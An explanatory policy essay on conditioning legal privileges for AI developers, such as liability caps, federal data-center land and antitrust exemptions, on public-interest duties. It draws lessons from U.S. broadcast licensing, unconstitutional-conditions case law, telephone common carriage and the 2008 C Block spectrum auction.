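# Conditioning Legal Privileges for AI Developers on Public-Interest Obligations

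## What a conditional privilege is and how to judge one

A conditional privilege is a legal advantage that a government gives a company in return for a duty. The advantage is one the company would not otherwise have, such as a license, a monopoly, a right to copy other people's work or protection from certain lawsuits. The duty, or condition, might be to serve every customer, publish a design or let inspectors in. Governments have made such bargains with broadcasters, telephone companies, drug makers and the owners of nuclear plants. Lawmakers now propose them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

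Most regulation works by mandate. A legislature orders everyone in some class to do something and punishes those who don't. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mandates. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and RAISE imposes similar requirements. A developer gets nothing in exchange for complying and has no right to decline. A company can decline a conditional privilege and stay in the legal position it had before the offer, which is its baseline.

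The right to refuse makes a condition gentler than a mandate. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (Huberfeld and Lawrence, 2026) gives the example of a subsidy for replacing old cars, which even an owner who loves their old car would presumably prefer to a ban on driving it. But a condition can also work where an order has failed. In 1963 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution prohibited racial segregation in federally funded hospitals, but hospitals across the South continued to segregate. Two years later Medicare began to offer hospitals payment for treating the elderly, on the condition, set by the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that they not discriminate. Most hospitals desegregated within months.

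### The privileges AI developers have or want

Developers have or are seeking five main privileges. One is a limit on liability, which several bills would give to developers that accept safety checks. Its value depends on how much developers would otherwise have to pay, and they can be liable even for what a chatbot writes. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that the First Amendment's protection of speech does not block a defamation claim over a chatbot's harmful false statement about a real person.

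Relief from state law is another such privilege. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The count probably overstates what relief would be worth to a frontier developer, because it includes everything the press calls AI legislation. Some of these laws cover deceptive campaign videos and fake intimate images, and many of those apply to the people who make or spread them. A few laws aimed at developers, such as SB 53, matter far more.

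Developers also want secure permission to train models on copyrighted work, but whether the law already allows this is in dispute. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors, citing conflicting rulings, asked a federal judge to let them appeal his ruling that Meta's training on their books was fair use, meaning copying that needs no consent. If training is already fair use, a statute that permits it gives developers little beyond certainty.

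The remaining two are public land and power for data centers, and exemption from antitrust law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so an exemption could protect rival developers from antitrust lawsuits if they agreed, for example, to delay releasing a risky kind of model.

### When a company accepts

The basic reasoning fits in two lines:

V = (value of the company's position with the privilege) − (value of its baseline position)

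The company accepts if V > C, where C is the cost that the duty adds.

C counts only the added cost. A developer that already spends heavily on testing gives up little by promising to test.

Take a developer that expects a certain type of lawsuit to cost it $60 million a year. A law offers immunity from those suits to any developer that pays for outside testing of its models, and the testing would add $35 million a year to its costs. The immunity is worth $60 million and the duty costs $35 million, so the developer accepts and comes out $25 million ahead. (All these numbers are invented.)

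Now suppose courts rule that developers are not responsible for most of what users do with their models, and the expected cost of the suits drops to $20 million. The immunity is then worth only $20 million, and accepting the offer would leave the developer $15 million worse off. The developer declines and the testing doesn't happen, even though the law offering the immunity hasn't changed.

Or suppose that the courts leave liability alone and a legislature orders every developer to pay for the same testing. The developer must now spend the $35 million whether or not it accepts the immunity, so C falls to zero. It will accept, and people harmed by its models will lose $60 million a year in claims. The public gets no extra testing in return, so a sensible government would withdraw the offer.

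The formula leaves out the company's aversion to ruinous risks and the effect on the public. The $60 million might represent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $6 billion judgment, and a developer could well pay more than $60 million a year to avoid that risk. The formula also predicts only what the company will do, and a bargain that suits the company may be bad for everyone else. In the example, the public benefits overall only if the testing prevents more harm than the lost claims would have compensated or deterred.

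### Five questions to ask of any bargain

1. What is the privilege worth? The answer has to start from the baseline, and it differs between companies. Immunity is worth more to a developer with many users and deep pockets than to a startup that nobody would bother to sue.
2. How exactly does the law define the duty? California's AB 2013, a mandate, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, works out what that gives an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of her drawings: perhaps the name of a dataset and the period of collection, but no searchable list of works.
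3. Who checks? In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supplied the Pentagon under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The terms were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the military used the model, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that case the company set the condition and the government owed the duty, but a regulator with no access to a developer's systems would be just as blind.
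4. What happens on breach? A small fine may cost less than the duty. Taking away the whole privilege may be so drastic that no regulator dares to do it, and there can be legal trouble as well. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had coerced the states by tying their Medicaid money to an expansion of the program, in a case where a state that refused could have lost all of that money.
5. What happens when the baseline moves? Courts and legislatures can empty a bargain or make it lopsided, as in the example above. Some laws provide for review or adjustment, and others leave the terms fixed for decades.

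### Rights that government may not buy

The U.S. Constitution limits the conditions government can attach to a benefit. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, government sometimes may not require someone to give up a right in exchange for a benefit if it could not have taken that right by order. This holds even when government had no obligation to offer the benefit.

The leading recent case on speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had authorized billions of dollars for private groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. It barred them from spending the money on promoting prostitution, and nobody challenged that. It also refused money to any group without a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected to this second condition, which the Court called the Policy Requirement. They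 feared that adopting such a policy would alienate some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes on HIV prevention.

The Court sided with the groups by six votes to two. It distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that use the program's money to control speech outside it. Congress may decline to pay for a kind of speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court had allowed a rule against advocating abortion in federally funded family planning projects because the same organizations could still advocate it through separate projects. The Policy Requirement did not allow that separation, since a group cannot hold one belief while spending federal money and another on its own time. Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition "is hardly clear", because a government can always describe its program broadly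 enough to include the condition.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought the distinction had no basis in the First Amendment. He argued that government may pick partners who share its aims, and that a group that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. "Not every disadvantage is a coercion," he wrote. His argument is strong where the benefit is small and the refuser is no worse off than before, but weaker where a company can hardly do business without the benefit.

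Five days after that decision, in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to property. Coy Koontz owned 14.9 acres near Orlando, mostly classified as wetlands, and wanted to build on 3.7 of them. He offered to give up the right to develop about 11 other acres. The water district wanted him either to shrink the project to one acre and give up development on the rest, or to keep his plan and also pay for work on wetlands that the district owned several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit.

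In his majority opinion in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District*, Justice Alito uses something close to the acceptance formula as a warning. An owner will probably agree to any demand worth less than the permit, "no matter how unreasonable". The demand therefore needs a "nexus" with the harm that the project would do, and "rough proportionality" to it. By five votes to four, the Court held that this test applies even when the agency denies the permit and even when it asks for money rather than land. An agency meets the test if it offers at least one alternative that does. The test does not cover taxes or ordinary user fees, and the majority stressed that the demand on Koontz burdened a specific parcel of land, so courts might not apply it to a licensing fee for AI models. It is still a useful rule of thumb for drafting conditions.

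The majority also said that a claim of this kind can succeed only if the government is asking for something it could not constitutionally have ordered outright. If a legislature could impose a duty directly, a company has no constitutional complaint when the legislature makes that duty a condition of a benefit.

### Conditions on what AI models say

The threshold matters for AI because it is unclear what government could order a developer to make its models say. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, because people have a right to receive information, and also protects a developer's choices of training data and guardrails as editorial control. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) also finds AI-generated content protected under prevailing doctrine, but considers the harms grave. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*,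 sees far weaker protection, because chatbots work as services that respond to individual users. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

If the protection is strong, a law that capped liability only for developers whose models endorsed an official view on a contested question would closely resemble the Policy Requirement. The endorsement would appear in the company's dealings with every customer, whereas an agency buying a model for its own staff has much more freedom to specify how that model answers. A condition that developers test whether their models help people build weapons, and block such help, is easier to defend than a required opinion, although a developer could use Barthold's view of guardrails to challenge the testing condition.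 Broadcasters are a special case, since the Court has long allowed government more say over what they air.

The limits of a liability cap's "program" are harder to identify, because a cap doesn't fund a particular activity. Huberfeld and Lawrence analyze only spending and leave other regulatory conditions to future work. Still, the *Koontz* majority listed tax benefits, public jobs and a business license among the benefits in the Court's earlier cases, so the doctrine would probably cover a liability cap too.

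The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already tested part of this. The Pentagon demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. In February 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. In August the district court in California accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever vendor it liked, but held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

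A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a narrower exclusion by two votes to one. It found that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term, according to the opinion reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This ruling did not overturn the first because the two concern separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The courts plainly disagreed about the government's motive, but both rulings are compatible with a narrower principle, that the government can insist on its terms when it buys but runs into legal trouble when the penalty for refusing reaches the rest of the company's business. TPAF (2026), in a brief supporting Anthropic,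 had framed the case in those terms, as one of unconstitutional conditions "outside relevant contracting".

It also mattered that officials, not Congress, set the terms. Huberfeld and Lawrence argue that courts should scrutinize conditions more closely when the executive branch creates them, because these conditions need no debate and can be secret, short-lived and aimed at one target. Courts are already reviewing many conditions, and judges cited the 2013 HIV/AIDS funding decision in 46 published opinions in 2025, compared with about a dozen a year before.

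### Conditions on what developers publish

A law that makes a company publish something compels speech, and Sokhansanj and Arnold set out three standards that a court might apply. Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate content, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and laws rarely survive it. For commercial speech, the *Central Hudson* test requires that a law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The lenient *Zauderer* test allows compelled disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

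The test case is AB 2013, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries it requires as commercial speech but applied *Central Hudson* rather than the lenient test, and he warned that xAI might still win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) makes the case for relaxed review because accurate information about a product helps the people who use it. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

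Safety reports may be harder to compel than data summaries. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made businesses give opinions on what was harmful. A report on whether a model could cause a catastrophe also calls for judgment, though about the company's own product rather than other people's speech.

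If courts uphold mandates like these, legislatures can require the information outright, and offering a privilege in return would be a waste. If courts strike them down, a trade becomes much more attractive but also much easier to challenge, since the threshold in *Koontz* would then be met. In such a trade, a legislature would be safest asking for facts about the product that the privilege covers. Asking for test results on cyberattacks in exchange for limits on lawsuits over cyberattacks would be a fairly easy case to defend, but asking for a pledge to agree with the government's view of AI risk would not be.

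## Broadcast licenses and the public interest standard

Congress set the terms for American broadcast licenses in the Radio Act of 1927 and kept them in the Communications Act of 1934. A radio or television station gets free and exclusive use of a frequency for a fixed term. In return, it must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a phrase that neither law defines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has issued the licenses since 1934, decides whether a station has met this obligation.

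Broadcasters supported a public interest standard. The FCC's *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter in its 2011 review of media policy, reports that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had tried to reduce interference by refusing some license applications, but the courts stopped him. Stations then drowned each other out in many large cities. The industry's trade association had already endorsed a test based on the needs of the public, since a license with duties attached was worth more to stations than a frequency that anyone could interfere with.

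Broadcast licenses are still valuable. In a notice reminding broadcasters of their duties, the FCC (2026) cited an auction, completed in 2017, that moved some television spectrum to wireless broadband. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to broadcasters that gave up channels they had been using for free. Television stations also have a right to be carried on cable, and Congress required the larger cable companies to set aside up to a third of their channels for local stations.

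Most of the benefit of a free license went to its first holder, though. Later owners generally bought their stations at a price that included the license, and they took on the public interest duty too. These owners could lose what they paid if the FCC takes the license away, so the agency has more power over them than one might expect with a license that the government gave away for free.

### The scarcity argument

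The main legal defense of the bargain is the Supreme Court's decision in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania radio station had aired an evangelist's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book against the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time under the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 policy requiring stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them.

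The Court upheld the order without dissent. It reasoned that the government has to choose some speakers and shut out the rest, because more people want to broadcast than the frequencies can carry and listeners would hear only noise if everyone tried. Nobody has a constitutional right to a license, and a company that gets one has no right to keep the frequency entirely to itself. The Court put first "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters". The stations warned that they would avoid controversial subjects if covering them might require giving away airtime. The Court called that danger speculative at best and said that the FCC could deal with it.

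Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Broadcasters are treated differently because frequencies are scarce, a justification the economist Ronald Coase had already attacked in 1959. He pointed out that almost everything is scarce and that government could allocate frequencies by price, as it does with land. Later spectrum auctions support his argument. If frequencies can be allocated by price, scarcity explains why stations need licenses but not why government should supervise what they air.

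Coase's objection does not refute a simpler argument, that the public owns the airwaves and can set terms for lending them. The FCC now relies heavily on this argument, although it also maintains that a television license still excludes every other would-be broadcaster from that channel in the area. But the government owns or controls many things that people need, and the unconstitutional conditions doctrine exists partly to stop it from using them to gain control over speech.

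### A penalty that the FCC rarely used

According to the FCC's 2011 review, the agency renewed well over 100,000 licenses in 75 years and refused only four renewals because stations had failed to meet their programming duties. Stations also lost licenses for other reasons, such as lying to the agency, but rarely for poor service to their communities alone.

The best-known case involved WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that largely kept Black speakers and civil rights views off the air, although about 45 percent of the population in its service area was Black. In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor a week of the station's programs and asked the FCC to refuse renewal. The agency replied that viewers had no standing to object and renewed the license for a year. A federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that viewers did have standing and ordered a hearing. After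 the hearing, the FCC renewed the license again, for the full three years. In 1969 the court threw out that renewal, called the agency's conduct "beyond repair" and opened the channel to other applicants. The FCC's 2026 notice quotes this ruling's description of broadcasters as "fiduciaries" of a public resource.

Since 1996 the law has made it even harder to refuse a renewal. The FCC must renew a license, now for eight years, if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. It can't compare the station with a rival applicant first. The agency can impose milder penalties, such as shorter renewals and fines, but the fines can be tiny. The FCC proposed fining two stations $4,000 each for airing news-style videos made by General Motors and by the maker of a cold remedy without identifying the sponsors.

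The Federal Communications Commission gave up many of its tools for enforcing the public interest standard. Between 1981 and 1987 it stopped requiring commercial stations to survey their communities' needs or to produce a minimum share of their programs locally. Today a station mostly reports on itself, by posting a list of the issues it covered and the programs that dealt with them.

The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in 1987 after concluding that the duty to be balanced made stations more timid, an objection the Supreme Court had dismissed in *Red Lion*. The news anchor Dan Rather had recalled that when he was a young reporter at a radio station owned by the *Houston Chronicle*, the station's staff would discuss how the FCC might react to a report, while the newspaper's journalists had no such worry.

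A very narrow policy against "news distortion" survived. The FCC acts only on evidence from outside the broadcast that the station's owners or managers deliberately distorted a significant event. Protect Democracy's *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels* (2026), a filing for former FCC officials of both parties, reports that the agency found violations in eight cases between 1969 and 2019, only one of them after 1982.

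### Children's television

Congress and the FCC tried to make one part of the public interest duty precise. The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped advertising during children's programs at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays. It also required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's license, whether the station had served children's "educational and informational needs".

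The advertising cap was easy to check, but compliance with the educational duty was much harder to judge. The FCC set no minimum number of hours and decided in 1991 that a program qualified if it furthered a child's positive development "in any respect". In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, read stations' renewal applications and found that they listed *The Jetsons*, *G.I. Joe* and *Leave It to Beaver* as educational. One station explained that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family in the future, taught children about life in the 21st century.

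Under rules the FCC adopted in 1996, a station that averaged three hours a week of "core" educational programming could get FCC staff to approve this part of its renewal. A program counted as core if education was a significant purpose of it, it ran for at least half an hour every week between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and the station stated its educational objective in writing and labeled it as educational on the air. A station that fell short had to show an equivalent effort or leave the decision to the commissioners. The three hours were in effect a safe harbor, but stations treated them as a requirement.

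The big test involved Univision, the largest Spanish-language network in the country. To meet the three hours, its stations had counted a soap opera about 11-year-old twins who swap identities. The United Church of Christ, which had brought the WLBT case four decades earlier, objected. In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million, then the largest such payment in the FCC's history. The agency had leverage because investors were waiting for its approval to buy Univision for about $12 billion. The payment was roughly 0.2 percent of that price, and delay could have cost the investors much more.

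Studies of the programs were less encouraging. Amy Jordan of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, who rated the shows in the first years of the rule, judged roughly a fifth to a quarter of them to have little educational value. *Educationally/Insufficient?*, a 2008 study by the advocacy group Children Now, rated 13 percent of the shows highly educational, 63 percent moderately so and 23 percent minimally so. The rule ended the most absurd claims and guaranteed a supply of passable programs, but it treated three dull hours the same as three excellent ones. In 2019, when many children were watching cable or streaming services instead, the FCC loosened the rule, letting stations count some short programs and move some hours to secondary channels.

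### The standard as leverage over speech

Most of the public interest duty never had a numerical standard, and in 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's new chairman, began to use the duty against broadcasters. Days before leaving office, his predecessor had dismissed complaints about ABC, CBS and NBC stations and a petition against a Fox station. Carr revived the complaints but not the petition against the Fox station. He told Congress that he was following agency precedent in the CBS case and treating it the same as the Fox case.

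The biggest dispute began in April 2026, when President Trump and the First Lady called on ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about them. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licenses did not expire until between 2028 and 2031. In its lawsuit, ABC (2026) calculated that the order came 2.5 to 5.2 years early.

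The agency gave a different explanation. In a letter to a member of Congress, Carr (2026) wrote that the FCC had been investigating since March 2025 whether Disney, ABC's owner, discriminated by race or sex in employment. He said that Disney's answers had been deficient and that the agency had also called in the licenses of another company, Bridge News. Citing the Fox petition, he accused Democrats of having used the FCC for politics themselves. In an interview reported by Noveck (2026) in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, he also said that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people", under which they get free use of airwaves worth billions and must operate in the public interest in exchange.

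The former officials represented by Protect Democracy answered that the renewal form doesn't ask about employment. Before that April, they wrote, the FCC had last demanded an early renewal in 1972, from a station that might have misled it in an earlier application. Two conservative groups had meanwhile asked the FCC in the same proceeding to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged bias. Their evidence included word choices, fact-checks and the number of minutes spent on particular topics. If those were grounds for refusal, the FCC would be editing the news, which the Communications Act expressly forbids.

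On November 25, federal judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review, writing, "This is not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech, and that the timing was no coincidence. The FCC says that she got both the facts and the law wrong. She declined, however, to bar informal threats, because ABC hadn't specified what future threats it feared (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).

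That gap matters because threats can work without any formal penalty. ABC's complaint describes how it weighed the risk of retaliation when it decided not to carry a presidential address live in July. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reported that at an October hearing, ABC's lawyer compared the wait for a decision on the renewals to sitting with its "head on a guillotine". Opening a review takes a regulator very little effort, but the company has to live with the uncertainty until the review ends.

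The FCC argues that Congress intended its standard to be broad and gave it a "supple instrument" because broadcasting changes quickly. *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026) reported in November that Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, wants a defined standard instead. Gomez has the stronger argument. A flexible standard might be tolerable if an agency used it only for frequencies and transmitter power, but this one also covers what stations say about the people who appoint the agency's members.

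### Mergers

A station renews its license every eight years, but a company needs the FCC's approval each time it buys stations, under the same public interest test. The presumption in favor of renewal doesn't apply to these purchases, and delay alone can make a deal fail. The agency has used this power for popular causes too. In 1995, while seeking approval to buy CBS, Westinghouse promised that the network would carry three hours a week of children's educational programs, a year before the FCC adopted that number for everyone.

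The promises in 2025 were about news and politics. In July the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. A few weeks earlier Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview. In September Carr publicly threatened action over a Kimmel monologue. Nexstar, a station owner that needed approval to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion, took the show off its ABC stations within hours, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar said the decision was its own. Outsiders can't tell whether it was, and they would have the same difficulty with almost any company that had a deal pending.

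More broadcast deals will soon depend on the FCC's judgment. For years a rule barred any company from owning television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of the national audience. The FCC voted to repeal it in August 2026, saying that the media market had changed enormously and that repeal would help local stations serve their communities (Federal Register, 2026). The agency will now review large deals case by case. A fixed cap is crude, but a company that stays under it doesn't need the agency's favor. The FCC also planned a vote on treating its local ownership limits in a similar way, according to Manfredi's *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules* (2026).

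### Federal land for AI data centers

An AI developer needs no federal license to train a model, so it receives nothing quite like a broadcaster's frequency. The closest equivalent is federal land for data centers, ideally with electricity nearby. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites that companies could lease for the largest AI data centers. Companies would have to pay the full cost of building, bring enough new clean power to match their use, meet security standards, and evaluate the national security implications of models developed on the sites.

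President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before anyone could learn whether its bargain would work. His replacement order expanded the benefits for large data center projects, which still included federal land along with faster permits and financial support, but dropped the duty to evaluate models. The next day the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

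The scarcity argument applies poorly to land. Two stations can't share a frequency, and only the government can assign frequencies, but a developer can build on private land. A federal site mainly saves the developer time. To use invented numbers, suppose a federal site lets a developer open a data center six months sooner, and that the head start is worth $500 million. Evaluating models might cost $50 million over the life of the lease, so the developer would accept that duty. If the lease also required clean power that added $600 million, the developer would build elsewhere and the government would get neither. The combined cost of the duties has to stay below $500 million, so a government that cares most about safety testing should be careful about what else it requires.

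A lease also binds only the companies that sign it. The tenant may be a cloud provider rather than the developer whose models run there, and a developer could train a risky model at another site to avoid the tests. The duty would have to cover every model trained even partly in the building, whoever trained it.

*Red Lion* best supports conditions that benefit those whom a privilege excludes. The Court justified Cook's airtime partly by the interests of the people whom government had shut out of the airwaves. If government gave a developer priority access to scarce electricity, the equivalent condition would require the developer to share computing time with universities or small companies that were denied that electricity. This reasoning offers much less support for a duty to test models, which is easier to justify by the risk the models pose.

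A lease that only required a developer to operate "in the public interest" would repeat the broadcasters' experience. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could open a review of the lease or delay a request for more power. Officials would have much less discretion if the lease instead required specified tests, before each new model's release, of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The experience with children's television suggests that developers would then do the minimum, so someone other than the developer should judge the quality of the testing.

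The remaining problem is how long such a duty lasts. Congress wrote the public interest standard into a statute, and it has survived 99 years. A president created the data center conditions by order, and the next president revoked them six months later. A signed lease would have been harder to undo because it would still bind both parties after a change of administration, although the government, as landlord, could agree to waive the tests.

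## Common carriage and the telephone monopoly

A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone who asks and can pay, on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. English judges applied this duty to innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods centuries before any regulator existed. A traveler who reached the only inn on the road at nightfall had nowhere else to go, so the innkeeper could not choose among guests. An innkeeper could still turn people away when the inn was full, or when they were drunk and violent.

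A carrier's duty, unlike a broadcaster's, doesn't depend on the government lending it a frequency, as Chief Justice Waite explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877. Illinois had capped what Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled the fourteen warehouses and agreed on prices every year. Ira Munn, who ran one of them, argued that the cap deprived him of his property. The Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Waite wrote that an owner who puts property to a use that affects the whole community "grants to the public an interest in that use", and can end the public's control only by ending the use. Justice Field dissented, objecting that this put every business at the mercy of the legislature.

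In practice, many carriers did receive government benefits. Railroads, for example, got land and the power to take more from unwilling owners. In 1887 Congress required railroads to charge reasonable rates and stop favoring some shippers over others, and in 1910 it extended federal oversight to telephone companies.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

The Bell company's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies sprang up. By 1907 they had almost half of the country's six million telephones. AT&T, Bell's parent, refused to connect most of the independents to its long-distance lines and bought many of the rest.

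In 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T under antitrust law. Congress was also considering nationalizing the long-distance network, according to *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*. On December 19, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the Attorney General with an offer. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T offered to sell its stake of roughly 30 percent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing telephone companies whenever the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal regulator, objected.

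In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson called it "very gratifying" that AT&T should volunteer to adjust to competition. But in the Jane Addams Digital Edition's *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), the financier George Perkins complained that the government was disrupting a partnership between the telephone and telegraph companies that had made overnight telegrams cheap.

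AT&T's privilege was relief from the lawsuit and, probably, from the threat of nationalization. It gave up less in return than it seemed to. Its promise to connect covered only long-distance calls, so someone with an independent telephone still couldn't call a Bell customer across the street. The Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root* describes the limit on purchases as a pledge to sell as many lines as AT&T bought, which allowed the company and its rivals to swap territory until each had towns to itself. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Commission approved them, and over the next 13 years the Commission approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests.

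### Regulated rates and a protected network

The Communications Act of 1934 moved oversight to the new FCC and set out the carrier's duties in Title II. A telephone company had to provide service on reasonable request, charge "just and reasonable" rates and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers. Regulators generally set rates to cover a company's costs plus a fair return:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + (rate of return × capital invested)

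If the allowed return is 7 percent, a company that adds $100 million of equipment can collect another $7 million a year in profit, so it has a reason to build too much and little reason to economize. AT&T also bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, and the FCC struggled to tell whether the prices were fair. The Justice Department sued over that arrangement in 1949 and settled in 1956 for a decree that, among other things, required AT&T to license its patents.

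AT&T cited its duty to run a reliable network as a reason to keep other companies' products off it. It banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled the agency in 1956. In 1968 the FCC struck down a ban on the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to the telephone network, and opened the market for equipment that customers could attach. The wider monopoly lasted until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local companies to settle an antitrust suit that accused it of obstructing long-distance rivals that needed to connect to its local networks.

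Defenders of the bargain credit it with universal service. Regulators let AT&T keep long-distance prices high and used some of the revenue to hold down local rates. The share of American households with a telephone rose from 37 percent in 1940 to about 90 percent in 1970.

Mueller (1993), in *Universal service in telephone history*, credits competition instead. He argues that between 1894 and 1921, the refusal of Bell and the independents to connect with each other pushed both to expand. A telephone was worth having only if the people you wanted to call were on the same system, so each side raced to sign up new towns and farms. In those years "universal service" was a slogan against competition, and it meant a single connected system rather than a telephone in every home.

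Mueller is persuasive about the network's origins. About 35 percent of households already had a telephone in 1920, and the share was barely higher twenty years later, although the Depression accounts for much of that stagnation. His account is weaker on the later climb to 90 percent. The subsidies probably helped, but so did rising incomes after the war. Subsidizing poor and rural customers directly would have been a cheaper way to help them. The monopoly met its duty to offer service, but in exchange the public paid high long-distance prices and went decades without rival equipment.

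### Pricing a duty in the C Block auction

The FCC's 2008 auction of the C Block gives a better measure of what an access duty costs. The block was part of the spectrum that television stations were about to vacate, and the FCC required its buyer to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice. The agency set a reserve price of $4.64 billion and promised to auction the block again without this open-platform condition if no bid met that price.

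Google wanted the condition but, in the view of most analysts, not the spectrum. According to Brusco, Lopomo and Marx (2008), in *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction*, Google kept raising its bid for the nationwide package until round 17, when it offered $4.71 billion and stopped. That bid was just above the reserve price, so the condition was certain to apply. In rounds 27 to 30 Verizon outbid Google region by region, by about $30 million in total. Google's only real cost was the lost interest on its deposit, which they estimate at $13 million, but it had risked winning the licenses if nobody outbid it.

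The usual way to compare spectrum prices is to divide the price by the bandwidth in megahertz and by the number of people the license covers.

| Block | Bandwidth | Price per MHz per person | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 MHz | $1.17 | Interference from television signals |
| B | 12 MHz | $2.70 | Small license areas, next to spectrum AT&T already held |
| C | 22 MHz | $0.77 | Open-platform condition, very large license areas |

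Verizon paid 72 percent less than the price of the B Block and 34 percent less than the price of the impaired A Block. Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2008), in *Using Auction Results to Forecast the Impact of Wireless Carterfone Regulation*, used prices from this auction and one in 2006 to predict that the C Block would have sold for $7.9 billion without the condition. They therefore put the cost of the condition at $3.1 billion, or 40 percent of the predicted price. Bazelon (2008), in *Testimony of Coleman Bazelon*, told a House subcommittee that the condition was very unlikely to explain anything close to the whole gap between the C Block and the B Block. He blamed the size of the licenses, which shut out smaller bidders, and rules that favored bids for the whole country.

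Bazelon's account fits Verizon's behavior better. Verizon had already announced that it would open its network to outside devices, and after the auction it told investors that the new spectrum would help it do so. Ford and colleagues also attribute everything their model leaves unexplained to the condition, and since only one block carried the condition, they can't separate its effect from that of the block's other peculiarities. Their $3.1 billion estimate is probably too high. Whatever the true figure, most of the cost fell on taxpayers, because bidders subtract the expected cost of a duty from what they offer.

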